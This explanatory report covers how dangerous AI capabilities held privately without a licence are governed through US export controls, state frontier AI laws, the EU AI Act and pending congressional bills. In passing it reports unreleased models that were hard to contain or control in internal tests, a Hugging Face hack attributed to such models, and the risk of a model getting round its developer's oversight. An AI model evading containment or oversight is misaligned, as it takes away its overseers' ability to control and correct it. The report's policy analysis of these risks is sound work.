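# Governing privately held AI capabilities that sit outside licensing regimes

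## What it means to hold a dangerous AI capability without a licence

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do, or has already produced, that could cause serious harm. Examples include finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software and weakening the encryption that protects online payments. A holder is any private company, large or small, or any person who has such a capability and can decide who else gets it. Private companies hold the strongest capabilities, chiefly the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

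A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments require one to keep many dangerous things, including plutonium and explosives. As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law requires one merely to possess an AI model. A company may train a model, discover that it is very good at breaking into computer systems, and keep it without a licence.

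A company that holds a dangerous AI capability without a licence may still be subject to other instruments. Export controls restrict what leaves a country or reaches foreigners. Custody arrangements determine who physically and legally keeps a capability, how it is secured, and who may authorise its use. International norms are expectations and duties shared by states, ranging from binding UN resolutions to voluntary declarations. They apply to a company only if a state turns them into law or the company chooses to adopt them. How much these instruments affect a company depends on what it holds and what it does with it.

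### Weights, access, findings and know-how

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that trained it. Anthropic, for example, has kept the weights of its "Model 2" in-house. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company's staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out largely on its own. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release.

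Access means sending requests to a model and receiving answers while the model stays on the holder's servers. The customer never has the weights, and the holder can close the account at any time. Anthropic gave a limited group of outside users access to Claude Mythos, a model with a notable ability to find and exploit severe software flaws. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, Anthropic widened that group from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on 2 June 2026.

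Findings are what the model has produced. A list of unrepaired flaws in a banking system is dangerous on its own, because someone who reads it may not need AI to exploit them. Know-how is the knowledge needed to repeat such results, including which training recipe worked, which line of attack succeeded, and how to set the model to the task. Much of this knowledge is in employees' heads, so they can take it with them if they resign.

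Any of these forms can leak without the others, and companies guard them separately. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had led researchers to weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. A thief who copied the model would still have to work out how to reproduce the findings, and copying the findings would not provide the model.

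The forms also differ in how far a holder can take them back. A company can withdraw access, but it cannot take back a finding from someone who has understood it, and it has no practical way to recall copied weights. Weights are the most productive form to hold because the holder can grant access and generate new findings indefinitely, but a single finding may do harm sooner if the wrong person learns it.

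### The acts that can bring law in

Law usually applies to what people do, but possession by itself is a state of affairs. Holding a capability can involve a fairly short list of acts by the holder and one event, theft, that happens to the holder.

| Act or event | What happens to the capability | Who else gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It comes into being, often before anyone knows how strong it is | Nobody |
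| Keeping | Weights, findings or notes stay in storage | Nobody |
| In-house use | Staff run the model for the company's own work | Nobody outside, though findings accumulate |
| Employing foreigners | A foreign engineer reads source code or technical details | Nobody outside, but US law may treat it as an export |
| Sharing | A partner or a government receives access, weights or a finding | Recipients the holder chose |
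| Selling | Customers pay for access or for a copy | Anyone the holder accepts as a customer |
| Publishing | The holder puts weights or findings where all can take them | Everyone, for good |
| Theft | A copy leaves against the holder's will | Somebody the holder may never identify |

Researchers call in-house use "internal deployment". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. They expected a growing number of systems, especially the most capable, to be deployed only internally, possibly for as long as they are in use. They reasoned that a company that uses its best model to automate its own AI research pulls further ahead of its rivals, so it has a commercial reason to keep that model to itself. If they are right, the acts in the table that involve no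 outsider will matter more each year.

For an American company, most of the other acts fall under export law. Sending goods, software or technology out of the country is an export, even if it is done by email. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for items with both civil and military uses. If an engineer in California who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident reads controlled source code at work, the EAR generally treats that as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. This is why hiring appears in the table, and why export law can apply to a company that has never sent anything abroad.

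BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a specific transaction without writing a public rule. It does this by sending the company an "is-informed" letter, which competitors may not know exists. The US government used export law against an AI developer in June 2026, when it issued an order to Anthropic.

The EAR generally does not cover information or software that its owner has made available to the public without restriction. A company may therefore need a licence to transfer a capability privately to one foreign customer, but generally not to publish it, even though publishing spreads it furthest.

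### Possession rules and transfer rules

In England a person needs a certificate to keep a shotgun, even one that never leaves its cabinet. This is a possession rule, which applies as soon as someone has the thing. Paintings above a certain age and value fall under a transfer rule, which applies only when someone sends the thing elsewhere. The owner can hang such a painting at home without permission but needs an export licence to send it abroad.

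Export controls are transfer rules, which have several advantages. The duty begins at a definite moment, a transfer usually involves a second party, and it often leaves records. Officials who control art exports, for example, don't need to know about every painting in the country as long as they make it risky to export one without permission.

A licensing regime that controls only transfers leaves gaps when applied to dangerous AI capabilities. A company that trains a model and uses it in-house for years has transferred nothing, so it needs no licence. Someone who steals the model can also hold it without applying for one. With remote access, a user abroad gets much of the benefit of the model while the weights stay in an American data centre. Whether this counts as a transfer depends on how the rule defines the controlled item.

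A possession rule would, in theory, close the first of these gaps, but it is hard to write. The state has to define in advance what nobody may hold without permission, and the holder of an AI model often doesn't know what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic explained in their joint statement that they test models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release. By then the company already holds the model. A legislature could instead use a proxy, such as the amount of computing power used in training, but this would catch some harmless models and miss some efficient dangerous ones.

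Findings and know-how are even harder to license. A researcher who works out a new way to break a cipher possesses it as soon as they understand it. Nobody can apply for a licence for an idea they haven't had yet, and banning research that might lead to one would also stop people who look for weaknesses in order to repair them. The workable duties probably begin just after discovery, when the researcher can be required to report the finding, secure it and share it only with certain people.

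Requiring a licence to hold a dangerous capability could also burden small firms more than large ones. Investor David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made a similar objection to a broader set of proposed duties on AI developers, though not to a possession licence specifically. He called them regulatory capture, meaning rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) contrast this with safety advocates' long-standing worry that smaller models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Both points apply more strongly to a possession rule than to most rules. Small firms would have to pay for compliance because the rule would cover every holder, but exempting them would leave out some of the holders least able to guard what they have.

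### What the law asks of a holder in December 2026

The closest thing to a federal statement on licensing is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its opening lines reject "overly burdensome regulation". National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* summarises the order as explicitly prohibiting mandatory licensing of model development or distribution, but its more detailed account says only that nobody may read the order's provisions as authorising such a licence. A clause of that kind creates no licence, but it does not stop Congress from creating one, and it leaves existing export law unchanged.

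The order set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer may submit a model for classified tests of its hacking ability. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, designates the model a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Mondaq judged that the scheme falls short of compulsory approval but seems meant to produce a similar result.

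By the autumn, some observers, including Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, considered the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner added that its framework was unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several.

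The phrase "no licence" needs qualifying, because a large American developer may in practice need the government's assent before it releases a strong model. That is still a kind of transfer rule, and it does not apply to a developer that never means to release its model. Informal pressure can go further. VandeHei also reported that the administration asked companies to pause a line of cryptographic work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Because a request is not a licence requirement, a company that declined would not be holding its model unlawfully for that reason alone.

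By early December, Congress had not required a licence to hold a dangerous AI capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills, all still proposals. The MONITOR Act, which comes closest to full licensing, would require approval before release. State laws such as California's, summarised in Tam's *United States*, oblige large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The EU's AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models mainly to placing them on the market, and does not require a licence to have one.

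### What companies are known to hold

This matters in practice because companies do not release everything they build. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have offered the public, and these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. It also reports that many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely, that staff were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted training to stop.

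The sources are anonymous, and outsiders have no good way to measure "far more powerful". The gap had looked smaller in August, when Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks but a smaller jump than the one its models had made with Mythos earlier in the year. Still, strong unreleased models almost certainly exist. Mills pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician publicly presented the proof after working with an unreleased version of Claude, whose weights stayed inside the company.

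The companies' replies did not contest the main point. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. VandeHei and Allen noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed part of the story a few days later, saying the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This is better evidence of the company's caution about releases than of how strong its models are.

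Anthropic's remark about internal models has some basis in past incidents. Mills attributed several of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In such a case, a transfer rule would not have applied to the holder until the damage was under way.

VandeHei wrote in Axios on 6 December that the companies holding these models "secure and police themselves". He reported a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' cryptographic work. The self-policing has some formal basis in an accord that the heads of six companies signed with Trump at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats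 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the signatories were the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But the accord is a promise by six firms about their own conduct. It does not cover a start-up with a strong model of its own, or a single researcher with a downloaded model and a list of unpatched flaws, because neither signed it.

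## What frontier AI laws require of a model that is never released

Three laws matter most for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) that its developer keeps in-house: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's AI Act. All three require developers to disclose, assess and report, but none requires them to obtain a license.

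Licensing powerful AI models was once a serious option, and OpenAI advocated it around the time of the first AI safety summit in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Since then, a rough consensus has formed around safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them.

### California and New York

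Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that revenue matters only for the "large" category. But most duties that concern in-house models fall on large developers.

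The statute requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. A developer therefore owes the public no report on a model it never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes other duties that apply without any release. A large developer's published framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, and must send state officials a confidential summary of those assessments every three months.

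Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. If a thief copied a developer's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would probably have nothing to report, even though a second, unknown holder would now have the model.

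New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as Tam notes. It has the same thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same duties, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, which include an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns.

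New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. They must renew the statement every two years. This is the closest either state comes to a possession rule, since operating an in-house model without filing is unlawful. However, developers only have to give notice, not get approval, and the statement identifies the company without listing its models.

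### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. There is no revenue test. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and begin when a company places a model on the market, so on a quick reading, a company has no duties for a model it never releases.

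Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers more than that. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the model plus the tools and interface that make it usable. It covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Recital 97, one of the notes that guide the Act's interpretation, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since staff rarely use a bare model, most models used in-house would be covered.

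The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it states that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant duties. This supports Kwon and Casper's interpretation for the strongest models, though they acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested. Their interpretation concerns in-house deployment in the EU, so a model that only staff in San Francisco use is probably outside the Act.

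A voluntary Code of Practice sets out what developers should do to comply. Signatories undertake to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must reassess a model when a change, such as a new tool or more computing power, materially alters what it can do. But developers submit the detailed report, with test results and a description of capabilities, when they place the model on the market. For a model used only in-house, regulators mainly receive the company's framework, which the code describes as "high-level".

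### Three gaps in the rules for in-house use

Kwon and Casper reached these conclusions by comparing the texts of the EU Act and its code, SB 53, RAISE, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. For each, they examined whether in-house use triggers any duties, how the rules deal with a model that keeps changing, and what regulators can find out. They did not study how companies behave under these rules, including whether they comply.

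One gap is scope ambiguity, where the legal texts leave it unclear when in-house use counts. One example is the word "extensively" in the two state laws. Neither law defines it, so it could refer to hours of use, the number of staff or how far the company relies on the results. A developer could call months of heavy use "testing" and put off the review.

Another gap is static compliance, which arises because companies can change an in-house model continuously while the rules are written for distinct versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company has judged each change too small to matter, it has nothing to disclose. The next quarterly summary might not reveal the change either, because it doesn't have to include the underlying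 test data.

The remaining gap is that regulators may not know what models developers have. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but it would have to know which developer to ask. An in-house model doesn't have the users, reviewers and competitors who notice what a released model does. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run an in-house model in breach of the bill for years unless an employee spoke up.

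This last problem is probably the most serious. A regulator could issue guidance on what "extensively" means, but it would do little good if officials could not see how much a company was using its model. Much of what outsiders know about the strongest unreleased models of late 2026 came from employees who spoke anonymously to reporters. New York's register will help somewhat because officials can use it to identify which companies to ask.

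Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model is used for, such as work the company relies on or tasks that involve sensitive infrastructure. Officials would then have to trust the company's account of how it uses the model. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model in-house would be easier to verify but only loosely related to danger.

### The bills in Congress

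Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills by early December 2026, and any not passed by early January will lapse. Their sponsors will probably reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The four main proposals would start to apply at different points in a model's life, but none would require a licence simply to keep a model.

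| Proposal | Training | In-house use | Release | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Large developers register; emergency orders possible | Quarterly summaries, outside assessments, emergency orders | Public report | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations; smaller developers escape most duties |
| MONITOR Act | No approval needed | No approval needed | Government approval | Developers that never release |
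| SAFE AI Act, draft | Possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Government tests beforehand | Government tests, with power to block | Size threshold unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Not covered | Developer must be able to shut the system down | Systems below $100 million in training cost or $500 million in yearly earnings |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include any theft of weights, even if it harmed no one, which is a clear improvement on the state laws. A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion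 and $10 billion.

A large developer would have to register with the Commerce Department before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, and send it a summary of in-house risks every three months. The specific penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year. That is small for a company with $1 billion to spend, although officials could also seek a court order. A very large developer would have to hire an independent organisation to assess its safeguards, including those for in-house use, at least every six months. The July text would require these organisations to hold a government licence, but it would not require one for the models.

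The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic sponsor. An order could therefore stop a company from using a model it already had. But the secretary would first need to learn about the danger, so the information problem remains.

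The July text would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but keeping those that protect the public more. The full text had not appeared by 29 November.

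This change would make little difference to in-house models at first, because the July text has quarterly summaries much like California's. But a state that later wanted to see the test data behind the summaries could probably demand it under the revised bill, which it could not do under the July text. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had objected more broadly to the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. He thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The revision has, however, weakened the bill's political support. Hashim and colleagues reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, was not formally on the new one.

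The other two bills in Hashim and colleagues' comparison would give the government more control, but at different stages. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for release, so a company could avoid needing approval by keeping its model in-house. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before in-house use as well as before release. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

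Of the four proposals, the SAFE draft would do the most about a model that a company never means to release. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Hashim and colleagues give no size threshold for either SAFE or MONITOR, and the effect on smaller developers will depend heavily on where their sponsors set one.

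The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, that cost more than $100 million to train, and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing.

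Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. That breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

Some politicians want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to have a federal charter to operate, as national banks do. Her proposal is the closest of these to a possession licence, although it would license the company rather than the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework, which is not yet a bill, does not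 define an "AI company".

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Amodei's outline for legislation, which would require risk assessments before training or in-house deployment. The outline also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced successors. This wait would restrict the in-house use that may give a company the most reason to keep a model to itself.

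### Small developers and regulatory capture

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is strongest where compliance costs are fixed. A company with $60 billion in revenue may pay little more for an annual audit and a team to write quarterly summaries than a company with $60 million, and the smaller company may give up on frontier models or sell itself to a competitor.

This worry extends beyond opponents of regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that warned of capture and "regulatory moats". Large companies can also benefit from weak rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim thought the draft was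 much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and read as though the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns.

Legislators have mostly responded by exempting smaller developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended its focus on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Such exemptions do not address the safety advocates' point that small models can be dangerous too. The July text would let officials raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, so the Act would cover fewer dangerous models if developers learn to build equally dangerous ones with less computing power.

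Revenue is an even worse guide than computing power to the danger of an in-house model, because a company that doesn't release its best models may earn little. A lab that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on training and earned nothing would not count as a large developer under SB 53 or RAISE, or under the July FRONTIER text, which requires both high spending and revenue. It would have to report incidents, but not submit quarterly summaries of in-house risks.

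It would make more sense to drop the revenue test for the cheapest duties. Registering a company and reporting stolen weights cost very little, even for a start-up, so Sacks's objection hardly applies to them. It applies much more to outside assessments every six months, which the July text reserves for very large developers.

SB 53, RAISE and the July FRONTIER text place their duties on the developers that train a model, so removing the revenue test would still not extend those duties to people who buy, download or steal a finished one.

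## The US export control on model weights and its exclusion of published models

For 22 months, US export rules contained an entry for model weights. It applied to anyone who sent the weights abroad, whether or not they had trained the model, so its terms covered the buyers and thieves whom the state laws miss. BIS never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026. Whoever writes the next control on weights will have to decide, as BIS did, how to treat models that anyone can download.

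BIS created the entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is the code BIS gives each item on its control list. The entry was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips.

### How the entry worked

The entry covered a model's weights if training the model took 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS treated computing power as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because models below that level were already in use around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

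Exporters had to count the operations used in fine-tuning as well as the original training, but not those used to collect data. BIS illustrated the count with a simple network, in which each item of training data takes about six operations per weight, two to process the item and four to work out how to adjust the weight. For a language model, an item is a token (a word or part of one). Training a simple model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would not be controlled. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would be controlled.

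BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to add the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations that trained it too. With both additions, a small model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train would count as at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ if the large one had taken 10²⁶.

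Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any foreign country, to move them from one foreign country to another, or to pass them to a new user within a foreign country. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient or its parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, which included Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from those places could usually receive weights without a licence under an exception. They could also store the weights in most other countries if the site met certain security conditions, but not in China, Macau or anywhere else under a US arms embargo.

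BIS (2025) waived the usual deemed-export licence for permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A Chinese researcher on the permanent staff of an American AI company could therefore work with the weights. The waiver spared companies a great deal of paperwork, but it also meant that the entry did little to stop such a researcher from taking know-how to a competitor.

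To cover weights trained abroad, BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. The rule treated weights as a product of the data centre that trained them. If the data centre ran on chips subject to US export rules, the weights were subject to those rules too, even if no American had worked on the model. A French company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Sweden would have needed BIS's permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. Fine-tuning the model on other hardware would not have changed this.

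The entry was still a transfer rule, so it did not affect a model that stayed in-house or one whose weights an American developer sold to another American company. BIS also imposed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model through an app or programming interface, because it wanted people abroad to benefit from the strongest models without having the weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic instead controlled access.

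### What counts as published

The broadest exclusion from the entry was for published weights. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, technology or software is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting weights on a website open to everyone meets this definition, but giving them to a hundred testers under confidentiality agreements does not.

Many models called "open" have licence terms, and Mondaq noted that whether their weights counted as published would depend on those terms. A ban on passing the file to anyone else probably affects whether the weights count as published, but a ban on using the model for crime probably does not, because it restricts use and not dissemination.

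BIS justified this exclusion by conditions in early 2025. It knew of no published model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it thought the benefits of open models, including for small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks "for now".

BIS also excluded closed models that were no more powerful than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if an equally good one was free. The test was to estimate how many operations it would take to match the best published model on a range of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate was outside the entry. To give exporters some certainty, the estimate was not supposed to fall as training methods improved.

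The entry also excluded published models that had been trained further in private, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the open-model figure, whichever was higher. These numbers come from the entry itself and are consistent with each other, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold. Mondaq instead gave 10²⁵ or 10 per cent, and BIS's own introduction to the rule gave 2 × 10²⁵ or 25 per cent.

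### How one foreign release could lift the control

Suppose an American company holds two closed models. Model A took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and Model B took 6 × 10²⁶. The best published model has an open-model figure of 5 × 10²⁵. Both closed models are above the threshold, so the company cannot send either to a Brazilian buyer without a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

A foreign company then publishes a much stronger model, and US officials estimate that matching it would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Model A used fewer than that, so it is no longer controlled, although the American company has not changed it. The allowance for further training also rises, from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A start-up could download the foreign model, use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to make it better at breaking into computers, and keep the result private. It could then sell the weights abroad without a licence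 under this entry.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the foreign release | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Model B | 6 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |
| Start-up's version of the foreign model | 9 × 10²⁵ on top of the published model | Does not exist | Not controlled |

Because the test compared amounts of computing, not performance, the exclusion would most benefit the company with the best secret training methods. Suppose the American company had a secret method twice as efficient as any published one. Model A would then perform like a model that took 6 × 10²⁶ operations, well ahead of the foreign release, and still be exempt from the control.

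The opposite could also happen. If the foreign company published an unusually efficient training recipe along with its weights, officials might put the open-model figure at only 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Model A would then remain controlled even if anyone could download something better. BIS probably did not intend this, since its introduction described the exclusion as covering "less powerful" models, but the entry's wording depended on operations.

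General benchmarks are also a poor guide to danger. A closed model might have average scores overall but be exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and the entry had no separate test for that skill.

### The repeal and the new control on remote computing

The rule's licensing requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month, under the Trump administration, BIS told its officials not to enforce them and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the repeal came in an interim final rule, effective on 19 November 2026, which removed ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights.

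The control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights. The EAR's general restrictions still apply to unpublished American weights, so a company generally needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country or to a foreign organisation on BIS's Entity List. But it could probably sell them to an ordinary buyer in Brazil or India without one, unless BIS has sent it an is-informed letter.

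The November rule focuses on chips. A new section of the EAR, 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them.

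This limit is low, since 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. They could, however, fine-tune a finished model or run it for many users, so the section could affect a Chinese company that already has a dangerous model and rents chips abroad to use it.

The section could also affect holders in other countries. Holland & Knight note that BIS counts computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, which includes computing provided to a foreign customer that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. A Singaporean start-up doing such work could lose its rented chips if the data centre failed to get a licence. If the start-up worked only for itself and had no Chinese parent, its use of the chips would not count towards the limit. The section also does not control the weights that the start-up already had.

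The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS nevertheless expects data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to these companies to obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, if they want to continue. A data centre operator with a large Chinese customer has good reason to challenge the requirement in court.

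### Who holds Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to make the model's weights available for download. A foreign release like this could have raised the open-model figure if BIS had been enforcing ECCN 4E091.

Once a company publishes weights, everyone who downloads them becomes a holder who can run the model, alter it and give it to others. Moonshot would still control its own online service, its unpublished training methods and its next model, but it could not recall K3 or prevent users from removing the model's safeguards. *Public Safety*, an assessment by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned that direct access to weights can let people remove safety features such as content filters.

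ComplexDiscovery reported that the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, around the time of the release. The Treasury also threatened sanctions. Under ECCN 4E091, heavy distillation from a closed American model would have added that model's training operations to K3's total. But publishing K3 would have excluded it from the entry, however large the total.

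US law can still affect Moonshot more than it can affect the model Moonshot has published. Putting the company on the Entity List would restrict what suppliers could send it, and section 744.24 could make it harder for Moonshot to rent chips for its next model. Treasury sanctions could stop Americans from paying for Moonshot's online service. They might not stop Americans from downloading the free weights, because the main US sanctions statute protects the exchange of "informational materials", though it is unclear whether weights qualify.

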